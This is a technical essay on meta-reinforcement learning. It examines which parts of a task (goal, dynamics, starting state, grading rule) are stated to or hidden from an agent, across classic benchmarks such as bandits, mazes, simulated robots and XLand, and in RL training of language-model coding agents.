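# Stated and Hidden Tasks in Meta-Reinforcement Learning and in the Training of Language-Model Agents

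## What a task is and what it means to hide it

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring procedure assigns its behaviour a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent on many related tasks to help it adapt quickly to new ones. Most of the classic work used simulated robots, mazes and slot-machine problems. More recently, developers have begun to train language models on large collections of tasks as agents that search the web or repair software over many steps. How closely this training resembles meta-RL depends partly on what information the agent has about its task when it starts.

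Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, trained a simulated "cheetah" to run at a target speed, which they drew at random between 0 and 2 for each task. The reward at every step was minus the absolute difference between the cheetah's speed and the target. The agent never received the target as an input, so it could learn about it only from the reward.

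*MCP-Universe RL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, trains a coding agent to fix bugs. Each task begins with a real bug report from GitHub. The agent, a language model with access to a command line, can search and edit the project's files and run any command. When it finishes, a test suite it has not seen scores the attempt 1 or 0. The agent therefore starts with a written description of roughly what it should achieve.

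### Tasks, episodes and trials

The standard mathematical description of a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, P_0, R, \gamma, T \rangle.$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the environment can be in and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability of moving to state $s_{t+1}$ after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $P_0$ is the distribution of starting states. $R(s,a)$ is the reward, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the cheetah, the state is the position and motion of its body, the actions are forces at its joints, $P$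 is the physics simulator, and $R$ is minus the gap between actual and target speed.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode $\tau$ is one attempt, in which the environment draws a starting state $s_0$ from $P_0$ and the agent acts for $T$ steps. The return, $G(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, is the discounted sum of the episode's rewards. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return in a single MDP.

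Meta-RL needs a unit longer than the episode. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) uses the trial, which it defines as a series of episodes in one fixed MDP. The agent keeps its memory between episodes and loses it when a new trial begins with a new MDP. In the paper's maze experiments, the walls and the target stay fixed throughout a trial, so the best plan is to find the target in the first episode and go straight to it in later ones.

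The objective that Beck and colleagues give for meta-RL scores an entire learning procedure over such trials:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \sum_{h=K+1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\big[ G(\tau_h) \big], \qquad \mathcal{M}^i \sim p(\mathcal{M}), \quad (\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_H) \sim (f_\theta, \mathcal{M}^i).$$

In each trial, the learning procedure $f_\theta$ interacts for $H$ episodes, $\tau_1$ to $\tau_H$, with a task $\mathcal{M}^i$ drawn from the task distribution $p(\mathcal{M})$. The returns from all but the first $K$ episodes are added up, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this sum over everything random. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that maximize this average. If $K$ is 0, every reward counts from the first step, while a larger $K$ lets the agent try risky actions in the first $K$ episodes without the rewards from those episodes counting.

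The procedure $f_\theta$, which Beck and colleagues call the inner loop, can take different forms. In the method of Finn and colleagues, it is a step of gradient descent. After the cheetah makes 20 runs, the algorithm uses the rewards from those runs to update the network's weights. In RL², the weights stay frozen during a trial. The agent is a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of numbers forward from step to step as its memory, and new evidence changes only this memory. In-context inference means working out a hidden feature of the task from what the agent has observed so far, without changing the weights. In a language model, the context (the text the model has read and written so far) serves as the memory, so a language-model agent is more similar to RL² than to the method of Finn and colleagues.

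### The task as a hidden state

An agent that does not know its task faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP has states, actions and rewards like an MDP, but the agent receives an observation $o_t$ instead of the state. A good policy therefore has to depend on the history of observations, not just the latest one.

Beck and colleagues show that meta-RL is a POMDP of a special shape. Its state and observation are

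$$s^{\mathcal{P}}_t = (\mathcal{M}^i, s_t), \qquad o_t = (s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}).$$

The hidden state pairs the identity of the current task with the ordinary state of that task. The agent observes the ordinary state in full, along with its own last action and the last reward, but it cannot observe which MDP it is in. That part of the state stays fixed throughout a trial, so each trial counts as a single episode of the POMDP.

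Why does the reward appear in the observation? A formula from Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, makes the reason plain. Write $w$ for the unknown task and $x_t$ for the ordinary state. The probability the agent should assign to each task, given its experience $\tau_{0:t}$, is

$$p(w \mid \tau_{0:t}) \propto p(w)\, p_0(x_0 \mid w) \prod_{t'=0}^{t-1} P(x_{t'+1} \mid x_{t'}, a_{t'}, w)\, R(r_{t'} \mid x_{t'}, a_{t'}, x_{t'+1}, w),$$

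where $R$ now stands for the probability of receiving a given reward. Evidence about the task can come from the starting state, from the way the environment responds to actions, and from the rewards. In the cheetah's case the starting state and the physics are the same for every target speed, so those factors cancel. Only the reward factor can tell one task from another. Take it away and the agent's beliefs remain where they began, however long it runs.

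An agent that can see the reward can infer the target speed quickly. If the cheetah runs at speed 0.5 and receives −1.0, the target must be 1.5 or −0.5, and since targets lie between 0 and 2, it is 1.5. If it runs at 1.0 and receives −0.3, the target could be 0.7 or 1.3, so the agent has to change speed a little and see whether the reward goes up or down. This change of speed is a simple case of exploration, which means taking an action for the information it provides.

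An agent has to plan more when the reward reveals less about the task. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) uses a small grid in which the goal is in an unknown cell. A Bayes-optimal agent, one that gets the highest expected return possible given its uncertainty, searches the candidate cells in an efficient order. A common shortcut is to guess a cell, walk there by the shortest path, and guess again if the goal is elsewhere. From its second episode, the Bayes-optimal agent performs as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. The guessing strategy takes six episodes to reach that level. The network trained in *VariBAD* reaches it in its third episode, with no change to its weights at test time.

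The researcher who designs the task distribution normally knows each task exactly, even when it is hidden from the agent. Humplik and colleagues use this knowledge to train part of their agent to predict the true task description. The agent does not receive that description at test time.

The older term "contextual MDP" covers both hidden and known tasks. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines it as a set of contexts plus a function that assigns an MDP to each context, all with the same states and actions. The paper's example is a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, gender or location. If the agent running the site can observe these attributes, the context is observable, and the agent only has to generalise correctly from one context to another. If it can't, the context is latent, as in meta-RL, and the agent has to infer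 it from the pages the visitor opens.

### What changes when the agent knows its task

If we add the task identity to the observation, so that $o_t = (\mathcal{M}^i, s_t)$, nothing in the state is hidden and the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with a larger state. The agent doesn't need its history, because the current state and the task together determine the best action. Training one policy on many tasks with the task identity as an input is called multi-task RL. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) writes the policy as $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, where $z$ encodes the task. Its robot-arm benchmark offers the same tasks in both forms, with the goal position either included in the observation or blanked out. Similarly, to get an upper bound on performance with the cheetah, Finn and colleagues trained an "oracle" that received the target speed as an extra input.

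The same collection of tasks, with the same rewards, can be a meta-RL problem or a multi-task one, depending on the agent's input. Liu's course notes, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe the difference as a change of interface, with a meta-RL policy receiving a small amount of experience in place of the task description that a multi-task policy receives.

Beck and colleagues call multi-task RL an easier version of meta-RL, because the agent does not have to explore to find out what the task is. They add that a description helps only if the agent can interpret it. If $z$ is only a serial number, a number that did not appear in training gives the agent no information about the task, and an agent that can gather experience may succeed where the agent with the label fails.

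The reduction also assumes that $z$ specifies everything that differs between tasks. A target speed does this for the cheetah, but it is much less clear that a paragraph of English does it for a coding agent. Zintgraf and colleagues mention a natural-language instruction, along with a goal position, as an example of the unknown description that a meta-RL agent lacks. Giving the agent that instruction may still leave it with a good deal to find out, because tasks can themselves be partially observable, as Beck and colleagues allow. For example, a programmer with a clear bug report can know exactly what the task is and still have to learn an unfamiliar codebase.

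### Four parts of a task

A task can be partly hidden, so it helps to ask which parts of it are. A task variable is any quantity that differs between tasks and affects which behaviour earns reward. It is stated if the agent receives it as input before acting, and hidden if the agent must infer it. There are four kinds of task variable. The goal is the outcome the agent is meant to bring about. The dynamics are the rules by which actions change the environment. The starting state is the state of the environment when the agent begins. The grading rule is the procedure that assigns reward to the agent's behaviour.

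The dynamics and the starting state correspond to $P$ and $P_0$ in the definition of an MDP. The goal and the grading rule are both part of $R$, and the meta-RL literature seldom has reason to separate them. For the cheetah they are nearly the same, since the goal is a speed and the grading rule measures the distance from it. They differ more in software tasks. The goal in a bug report might be that a program should stop crashing on empty files. *SWE-Master* (2026), a training recipe for coding agents, uses a typical grading rule, which gives a reward of 1 if the agent's patch passes every test in two specified groups and 0 otherwise. One group contains the tests that the bug caused to fail, and the other contains tests that already passed and must keep passing. The bug report describes the crash and need not mention the tests.

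| Part of the task | Cheetah with an unknown target speed | Coding agent with a bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hidden | Stated in words, perhaps incompletely |
| Dynamics | The same in every task | The same command line in every task |
| Starting state | Drawn in the same way in every task | Hidden until the agent reads the files |
| Grading rule | The same formula in every task | Hidden; each project has its own tests |

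Several cells of the table contain neither "stated" nor "hidden". Something that is the same in every task is not a task variable, and nobody needs to tell the agent about it, because training can build it into the weights. The line between dynamics and starting state is partly a convention. A project's code could count as part of the dynamics, since it determines what happens when the agent runs it. Here a repository's contents count as part of the starting state, because the agent finds them on arrival and can change them.

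Each part of a task can be stated or hidden independently of the others. Duan and colleagues' maze agent has to discover both the walls and the target. One could give it the target's coordinates and leave it to discover the walls, or give it a floor plan and leave it to find the target. A single label for the whole setup, such as "meta-RL" or "multi-task", doesn't show which parts are hidden.

### One rollout of a language-model agent

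*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses "agentic reinforcement learning" (agentic RL) to mean training in which a language model acts over many steps in an environment it can only partly observe. The paper contrasts this with earlier tuning on human preferences, where an episode consisted of one prompt, one response and one score. In agentic RL the model outputs both text and actions, including actions that fetch information and actions that change the environment.

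A rollout is one complete episode generated for training. In the bug-fixing setup of Luo and colleagues, the software starts each rollout by preparing a new isolated copy of the project at the version that contains the bug. Rollouts can't share a copy because their edits would interfere with each other and make the score unreliable.

The model then receives its prompt. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which describes a similar way of training coding agents, gives a typical example. The prompt starts with general instructions to act as a software engineer, a list of the available tools, and a requirement to make exactly one tool call per turn. It then gives the title and text of the bug report and the working directory. The model has no other input before it acts.

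In each turn, the model writes a tool call, such as a command that searches the project for a function name. The software runs the command and adds the output, shortened if it is very long, to the context. The model reads the enlarged context and writes its next call. It may open a file, change a line, or run some of the project's tests and read the error messages. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, the episode ends when the agent submits its patch or after 50 turns.

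In the setup of Luo and colleagues, an evaluator grades each attempt only after the agent has finished editing its copy of the project. The evaluator runs the hidden tests in that same copy and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they do not. The training software stores the score with the record of the rollout and a mask that marks which tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) came from the model and which from the tools. The model makes eight attempts at each task, and the algorithm compares their scores. If two of the eight pass, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempts score 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. The algorithm rescales these differences, then changes the weights to make the model's tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. Over 60 training steps, the success rate in this experiment rose from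 about 0.11 to about 0.43.

The score, then, goes to the weight update and not into the model's context. The next attempt begins with a fresh prompt and no trace of the last one. Formal descriptions of agentic RL have the same structure. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) the policy takes a goal in natural language and an observation as its inputs, and the reward arrives once, at the end of the episode. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) has a space of instructions that specify the goal, next to an environment state that the agent does not observe. The history on which the agent acts in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) is

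$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

with observations and actions but no rewards, even though the environment produces a reward at every step.

An RL² agent, by contrast, receives at each step the new state, its last action, the reward for that action and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Both setups are POMDPs, but they pose different problems because only the RL² agent observes its reward. A POMDP does not ordinarily include the reward among the observations. Humplik and colleagues call conditioning on past rewards a subtle but important generalisation of the usual assumption, and meta-RL needs it because the reward may be the only clue to the goal. The coding agent can do without that clue to the extent that its instruction supplies the goal. It must get its evidence about everything else from tool outputs. These are distinct from the final score, but they can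 be highly informative, and a test that the agent runs for itself may predict the score rather well.

Even if the software added the final score to the context, the agent could not use it, because the score would arrive after the last action. In the notation of the meta-RL objective, the usual agentic setup has single-episode trials, with $H = 1$ and $K = 0$.

Some recent work gives language-model agents longer trials, made up of several attempts at one task. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lets a model attempt a task up to three times from the same starting state, keeping its earlier attempts and its written reflections on them in the context. A new attempt begins only if the previous one failed, so an agent that is trying again can infer that its last attempt failed. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*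 (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) runs a fixed number of attempts at each question, whatever the result. Its algorithm also adds each attempt and a reflection to the context, but it uses the reward only to update the weights, so the model has to judge from the search results and its own reasoning whether its last answer was right.

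## What classic meta-RL hides and what it tells the agent

A common summary of meta-RL, that the agent infers its task from reward, fits some standard benchmarks better than others. It is accurate for the cheetah, since nothing else the agent observes depends on its target speed. In some other benchmarks, the agent learns most of what it needs by watching what its actions do, and in one of the largest it receives its goal as an input.

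### Bandits, where only the reward is informative

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, that pay out at different rates. Duan and colleagues gave each arm its own probability of paying a reward of 1, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and drew new probabilities for every trial. Pulling an arm changes nothing in the environment, so the agent has no state to observe and sees only which arm it pulled and what it received. The goal in every trial is to collect as much reward as possible. The payout probabilities are a hidden grading rule because they determine how pulls turn into reward.

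*Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson et al., 2016) tested whether the agent needs to see the reward. The researchers trained a recurrent network on 20,000 two-armed bandits, with 100 pulls on each. At every pull, the network received its last action, the last reward and the current pull number. They then froze its weights and tested it on new bandits. It lost less reward to bad pulls than two standard algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, but more than the Gittins index, which is Bayes-optimal for this problem. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's input and changed nothing else, performance fell to chance.

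In this experiment, the training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the weights, and the network uses it as an input to identify which bandit it is playing. Removing the input takes away only the second use. The network can still learn from training what is true of all bandits, but not which arm is better in a newly drawn one.

Not knowing the arms' probabilities lowers the agent's reward mostly at the start of a trial, so the average loss per pull shrinks as the trial gets longer. An agent that knew the best of five arms would earn 5/6 per pull on average, the expected maximum of five uniform draws, while random pulling earns 1/2. Over 10 pulls, those averages give totals of 8.3 and 5.0. The RL² agent of Duan and colleagues earned 6.7, which closes about half of the gap between them. It closed 86% of the gap over 100 pulls, earning 78.7, and 91% over 500 pulls, earning 401.6.

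The agent did worse relative to the Gittins index on the largest problem, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, where it earned 438.9 against the index's 463.7. The researchers then trained the same network to imitate the index's choices, and it matched the index's score. The network could therefore remember and use enough evidence, but reinforcement learning had not trained it to do so in the best way.

What an agent can conclude from a reward also depends on the tasks it trained on. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues linked the two arms of a bandit so that their payout probabilities always added up to 1. A payout from the left arm was then also evidence against the right one. Agents trained on linked arms did better on such bandits than agents trained on independent arms, but worse on bandits with independent arms. Nobody told either kind of agent whether the arms were linked. Each had learned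 the pattern of its training tasks in its weights and applied it even to bandits that didn't fit it.

In another of their bandits, the agent has to give up immediate reward to get information. There are eleven arms, and the agent has five pulls. One of the first ten arms, the target, gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The eleventh arm gives one tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.2 means that arm 2 is the target. The eleventh arm is the worst first pull for immediate reward, averaging 0.55 compared with 1.4 for a random pull among the other ten. But an agent that starts with it can then pull the target four times, for an expected total of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55. An agent that ignores it and tries the other arms one by one, staying with the target if it finds it, can expect 11. The trained network learned to pull the eleventh arm once and then the target.

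A reward of 0.2 adds very little to the agent's return here, but it identifies the task completely. To use that information, the agent has to observe the reward and act on it within the same trial, which it could not do if the reward were used only to update the weights.

The hidden variable can also be more abstract than a set of probabilities. In a third variant, the probabilities changed during the trial, slowly in some trials and quickly in others, and the agent could tell which kind of trial it was in only from its history of rewards. When the probabilities change quickly, old rewards predict new ones poorly, so the agent should give more weight to recent rewards. Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning model to the network's choices and found that the network's effective learning rate was higher in the fast-changing trials, even though its weights were fixed.

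### When the agent can see what its actions do

Bandits have essentially no dynamics, but Wang and colleagues also used a three-state problem that does, which neuroscientists know as the two-step task. From the first state, one action leads to state 2 with probability 0.75 and to state 3 with probability 0.25, and the other action reverses these probabilities. One of the two later states gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Which state has the higher reward probability changes from trial to trial, but the transition probabilities stay fixed.

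The trained agent behaved as if it knew the transition probabilities. Suppose it chose the second action, reached state 2 through an unlikely transition, and received a reward. A naive learner would repeat the second action because it had just led to a reward. The agent tended to switch to the first action, which leads to state 2 more reliably. Its input did not need to describe the transitions, and did not, because they were the same throughout training. The agent did need the reward to find out which state was the good one, and it again performed at chance without the reward input.

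Duan and colleagues also made the transitions differ between tasks. Each of their random MDPs has 10 states and 5 actions. For each MDP, they drew a new average reward and new probabilities of moving to each state for all 50 state-action pairs. Every episode lasts 10 steps and begins in the same state.

At each step in such a task, the reward gives the agent evidence about how rewarding the last action is, and the next state gives it evidence about where that action leads. In Humplik and colleagues' formula for the agent's beliefs, neither the transition factor nor the reward factor cancels. An agent that saw only its rewards might learn that an action yields a high reward in state 7, but this would help little if it didn't know how to reach state 7.

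Ten episodes give the agent 100 steps, an average of two for each combination of state and action. With this little experience, the RL² agent earned a reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best of six standard algorithms. With 100 episodes, it earned less than the best standard algorithm (1,913.7 against 1,973.9). Duan and colleagues think the RL² agent did better with few episodes because it stopped exploring sooner, which makes sense when there is no time to learn the whole MDP.

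In their maze, the reward hardly helps the agent search for the target. The agent receives +1 for reaching the target, −0.001 for hitting a wall and −0.04 for every time step, so until it arrives, its reward is almost the same wherever it goes. It finds the target, a red block, using camera images. In small mazes, the average length of its successful paths fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second. In mazes larger than any it had trained on, the average fell from 180.1 to 151.8. The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again.

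In every trial, the goal in the maze is to reach the red block. The positions of the walls and the block vary between trials, and they count as the starting state. Like a coding agent in an unfamiliar project, the maze agent has a known target but has to find its location.

In contrast, an experiment by Wang and colleagues, modelled on Harlow's studies of monkeys in the 1940s, showed the agent everything except which option was right. The agent saw two unfamiliar photographs side by side and earned +1 for looking at one and −1 for looking at the other. The same photograph stayed the good one for up to ten rounds, while the two changed places at random. A trained agent had to guess in the first round but chose correctly from the second round onward, whether or not its guess had been right, with photographs it had never seen in training. A single reward of either sign was enough because the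 agent had learned that exactly one of the two photographs is good.

### Target speeds, directions and positions

The common summary best fits the simulated-robot experiments of Finn and colleagues, who trained a four-legged "ant" as well as the cheetah. The ant had the same kind of reward, with target speeds up to 3 instead of the cheetah's 2.

Two rewards received at different speeds are usually enough to identify the target speed. If the cheetah runs at 1.0 and receives −0.5, the target is 0.5 or 1.5. If it then runs at 1.2 and receives −0.3, the target is 0.9 or 1.5, and only 1.5 fits both rewards. This example assumes that the reward depends only on the speed difference, as Finn and colleagues describe it. Rewards for simulated robots often include a penalty for effort. With a penalty of 0.1, the first reward would mean a difference of 0.4, so the target would be 0.6 or 1.4. The penalty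 makes the inference harder, but the agent can learn in training to allow for it if its formula is the same in every task and depends on the agent's own movements.

Knowing the target would help the agent a good deal. A cheetah with no information could do no better than run at 1.0, the middle of the range, and would miss the target by 0.5 on average. It would lose an average of 100 points over an episode of 200 steps, not counting points lost while getting up to speed. A cheetah that knew the target could avoid nearly all of this loss.

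In other experiments, the robots had to run forward or backward, and the reward was their speed in the direction chosen for that task. Only the direction is hidden, which is one bit of information, and the first movement either way should reveal it.

Finn and colleagues also trained a point that moves on a flat surface towards an unknown goal position. The agent observes its own position, and its reward is minus the squared distance to the goal. One reward places the goal on a circle around the agent, and the agent can locate it exactly from three. Suppose the agent starts at (0, 0) and receives −0.25, which means the goal is 0.5 away. It moves to (0.1, 0) and receives −0.20. Subtracting one squared distance from the other gives the goal's first coordinate as 0.3, so the second must be 0.4 or −0.4. The agent then moves to (0.1, 0.1), where the reward is −0.13 if the second coordinate is 0.4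 and −0.29 if it is −0.4.

In Finn and colleagues' method, the agent does not reason this way, because the reward affects its policy only through a gradient step. For the speed tasks, each gradient step uses 4,000 rewards (20 runs of 200 timesteps), although two could have identified the target. The comparison is a little unfair, because the update also has to change how the agent runs. Still, it shows the difference between how much information the reward provides and how well a particular agent uses it. Even this agent needs the reward at test time, though it never receives it as an input.

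The researchers also trained an ordinary policy on all the tasks at once, without telling it the goal, and then fine-tuned it on a new task. This sometimes worked worse than starting from random weights. When tasks call for opposite behaviour and the policy cannot tell them apart, training on all of them pushes it in conflicting directions.

Meta-World, the robot-arm benchmark of Yu and colleagues, can hide a goal position in much the same way. In *XLand-MiniGrid*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) count it among the older benchmarks in which the hidden part of each task is just a few numbers, such as the location of a goal or a change in the robot's body. They see this as a weakness because methods that work on such benchmarks may fail when the agent has more to find out.

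### XLand 2.0, where the agent knows its goal

DeepMind built a much larger collection of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world called XLand. In the first version, a task consisted of a landscape, movable objects and a goal for each player, and the agent received an encoding of its goal. Research on that version measured how well agents did on their first attempt at new tasks, so it is closer to multi-task RL than to meta-RL.

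DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, kept the stated goals and added dynamics that differ from task to task. Their agent, AdA, is a large network that keeps its memory across several attempts at one task. During training it made between one and six attempts, each lasting between 10 and 40 simulated seconds. (The team calls one attempt a "trial" and the whole series an "episode", the reverse of the usage of Duan and colleagues.)

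A goal in XLand is a true-or-false condition, such as "hold a black cube" or "the yellow sphere is near the purple pyramid". The agent receives it as six numbers, which give the relation, the shape and colour of each of the two objects, and whether the condition is negated. The agent gets a reward for every frame in which the condition holds. It is therefore told the full goal, and the reward is computed from that goal in the same way in every task.

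The new dynamics take the form of production rules. Each rule has a condition and a list of objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects named in it disappear and the objects on the list appear. A rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube whenever they come near each other. The agent also receives a description of these rules, but the software can mask it in three ways:

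| Masking | What the agent receives about the example rule |
|---|---|
| None | Yellow sphere near black cube produces purple cube |
| The whole rule | A rule exists |
| An object, here the black cube | Yellow sphere near unknown object 1 produces purple cube |
| The relation | Yellow sphere in unknown relation 1 to black cube produces purple cube |

Because unknown objects are numbered, the agent can tell that two rules involve the same object if "unknown object 1" occurs in both. The team randomly chose the kind of masking and the parts to mask when generating the training tasks, so which dynamics are stated and which are hidden varies from task to task. The agent has to use whatever description it gets and find out the rest by experiment.

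In a test task called "Wrong pair disappears," the agent must hold a black cube, but the world contains none at first. There are two hidden rules. One creates the cube from objects that are present, and the other destroys the objects needed to create it. The agent's reward is zero until it first holds a black cube, so combining the wrong pair of objects earns the same as standing still. The agent can see the difference on the screen, though, because objects vanish or new ones appear. Until its first success, the reward gives it almost no information about which rules apply, so it must learn them from what it sees.

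With one or two attempts, AdA tried different combinations and came across either the solution or a dead end. With more attempts, it collected the right objects and combined them more efficiently. Extra attempts improved its score on more than 80% of 1,000 test tasks it had not trained on. A reset puts the objects back but does not erase the agent's memory, so a dead end in one attempt is useful evidence in the next.

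The team also wrote four tasks with the same landscape, goal and number of hidden rules, so they look identical to an agent that is just starting. In one, the agent has to bring together two objects of the same colour. In another, it has to use three rules in sequence. In a third, two of the three rules lead to dead ends. In the last, it must destroy a black sphere before making the goal object, or the two will annihilate each other. The agent knows its full goal in all four tasks, but each requires different behaviour, so it cannot work out from the goal alone what to do.

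Part of the starting state can be hidden as well. In "Two doors", the object the agent wants is behind one of two large obstacles at opposite ends of the world, and the agent has time to reach only one per attempt. An agent that looks behind the wrong one learns where to go next time.

An agent can also get the information from another player. In one type of two-player task, which the team calls information asymmetry, the players share a goal, but one sees all the rules and the other sees none. The second player can learn by watching the first. The same task variable can therefore be stated to one agent and hidden from another in the same world at the same time.

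In a related experiment, the Adaptive Agents Team let an expert control AdA's body for the first attempt while AdA only received the observations. On 30 hand-written tasks, AdA's median score afterwards was higher than without the demonstration, though lower than the expert's. The demonstration helped most with short routes and with solutions that needed at most two rules. When a solution needed three or more, AdA tended to remember only some of them and went back to exploring. AdA had never trained with demonstrations, so it was applying its general way of learning from observations to a new source of evidence.

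A task can be hard even when all its rules are stated. In the task "Small workstation", the player must combine eight objects on top of a high plateau without knocking any of them off. In the version with all rules visible, AdA succeeded and human players failed. The team attributes the human players' failure to the difficult controls.

AdA also receives the number of attempts it has left, but its average score on the first attempt was almost the same whether it had one attempt or eight. In principle, an agent with eight attempts should act differently, because it can use the first to explore and still have seven left to score well. The team suggests that giving up reward to explore may not help in these tasks, or that training may have discouraged it by rewarding every attempt and discounting later rewards. The experiment does not settle which explanation is right, but it shows that an agent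 can receive relevant information without any visible change in its results.

AdA is a meta-RL agent by any ordinary definition, because it trains on a distribution of tasks, keeps its memory across attempts and adapts without changing its weights. It is told its goal but still needs to adapt, because it has to discover what it isn't told about the rules and layout of the world.

### XLand-MiniGrid, with and without the goal

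Nikulin and colleagues adapted the idea of XLand to a two-dimensional grid that runs much faster. XLand gives the agent the goal, but in their main experiments the agent receives neither the goal nor the rules. They call this the pure meta-learning setting, in which the agent has to uncover everything about the task by exploring.

In one of their example tasks, the goal is to place a red circle next to a green circle. No red circle exists at first, but the agent can make one by putting a blue pyramid next to a purple square. If it puts the purple square next to a yellow circle instead, it can no longer solve the task in that attempt. The objects' positions change at every reset, while the goal and the rules stay the same throughout the trial. The agent sees only the part of the grid around it.

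Hiding the goal changes what an agent can learn from seeing a rule take effect. In XLand, where the goal is stated, an agent that needs a black cube can tell it has made progress as soon as one appears, before it receives any reward. In the grid, an agent that sees a red circle appear has learned a rule but can't tell whether the circle is useful. Rules there change objects, while goals only test a condition, so neither object changes when the agent first puts the red circle next to the green one. The agent has to learn that this was the goal from the reward and the reset that follows success.

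The search can be large. Ten colours and seven shapes make 70 possible objects, and "one object next to another" alone allows 2,415 pairs. Any one task contains only a few of these objects, but some do not exist until the agent makes them. A task can have up to 18 rules, some of which lead only to dead ends. The default limit on an attempt is three times the number of cells, or 507 steps on a 13-by-13 grid. Nikulin and colleagues chose this limit to stop agents from solving a task by trying everything from scratch in each attempt.

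They trained an RL² agent on these tasks and measured its total reward over 25 attempts. They focused on the 20th percentile, the score that the agent exceeds on four tasks out of five, because easy tasks dominate the average. The agent remained far from the best possible performance, even after a trillion training steps on the most varied set of tasks. When they left some types of goal out of training, the agent did much worse on those than on familiar types, even with the simplest set of tasks. An agent infers a hidden goal by choosing among the kinds of goal it has learned to expect.

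In an appendix, Nikulin and colleagues describe an experiment in which they gave the agent both the goal and the rules, encoded as vectors, along with its view of the grid. They trained it on 65,536 tasks and tested it on 1,024 new ones. The agent could solve simple sets of rules, though not optimally, and its 20th-percentile score was close to zero.

The experiment shows that giving an agent the goal and the rules does not ensure that it can use them. The agent must still learn what the encodings mean, plan a sequence of steps from rules it has never seen in that combination, and find the objects in the grid. An agent that fails at a fully described task may have a problem with planning or with reading the description, and more exploration would not necessarily help. The result does not show that the information is worthless. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and they did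 not run a matched comparison with the agent that had to explore, so it does not measure how much the description helped.

In all of these benchmarks, the reward agrees with the goal. A cheetah at the right speed gets the highest reward, and an XLand agent is rewarded exactly when its condition holds. An agent that discovers the grading rule therefore also discovers what the designer wanted, so the last column below contains few surprises. "Seen" means that the agent can find the information by looking around or trying actions.

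| Benchmark | Goal | Dynamics | Starting state | Grading rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits with fixed payouts | Same in every task | Same in every task | Same in every task | Hidden payout probabilities; revealed by reward |
| Two-step task | Same in every task | Same in every task | Same in every task | Hidden; reward shows which state pays |
| Random MDPs | Same in every task | Hidden; seen in the transitions | Same in every task | Hidden; revealed by reward |
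| Image-based maze | Same in every task | Same in every task | Hidden layout and target position; seen in images | Same in every task |
| Running at a target speed | Hidden; revealed by reward | Same in every task | Drawn in the same way in every task | Same formula in every task |
| XLand 2.0 | Stated | Stated, partly hidden or fully hidden; seen when objects change | Partly hidden; seen in images | Same formula in every task |
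| XLand-MiniGrid, main version | Hidden; revealed by reward and the reset after success | Hidden; seen when objects change | Partly hidden; seen nearby | Same formula in every task |
| XLand-MiniGrid, goal and rules supplied | Stated | Stated | Partly hidden; seen nearby | Same formula in every task |

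## An instruction as partial evidence about the task

An XLand 2.0 agent receives six numbers that fully specify its goal, but an instruction in English seldom specifies a goal so completely. For example, when a user asks a coding agent to make a program sort its list of customers, the request rules out nearly everything else the agent could do, but the user might want the customers ordered by surname or by the date they joined. The request makes some orders more likely than others without stating which one the user wants, so the order isn't hidden in the way the cheetah's target speed is. To describe such cases, we need probabilities as well as the labels "stated" and "hidden".

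### The posterior over tasks

Let $z$ be the task, meaning the values of all its task variables, and let $x$ be the instruction. The prior $p(z)$ is the probability of each task before the agent reads anything. After reading, the agent should hold the posterior

$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid z)\, p(z)}{\sum_{z'} p(x \mid z')\, p(z')}.$$

The likelihood $p(x \mid z)$ is the probability that a person with task $z$ in mind would write instruction $x$. Humplik and colleagues use the same rule for the cheetah, with rewards as the evidence instead of words.

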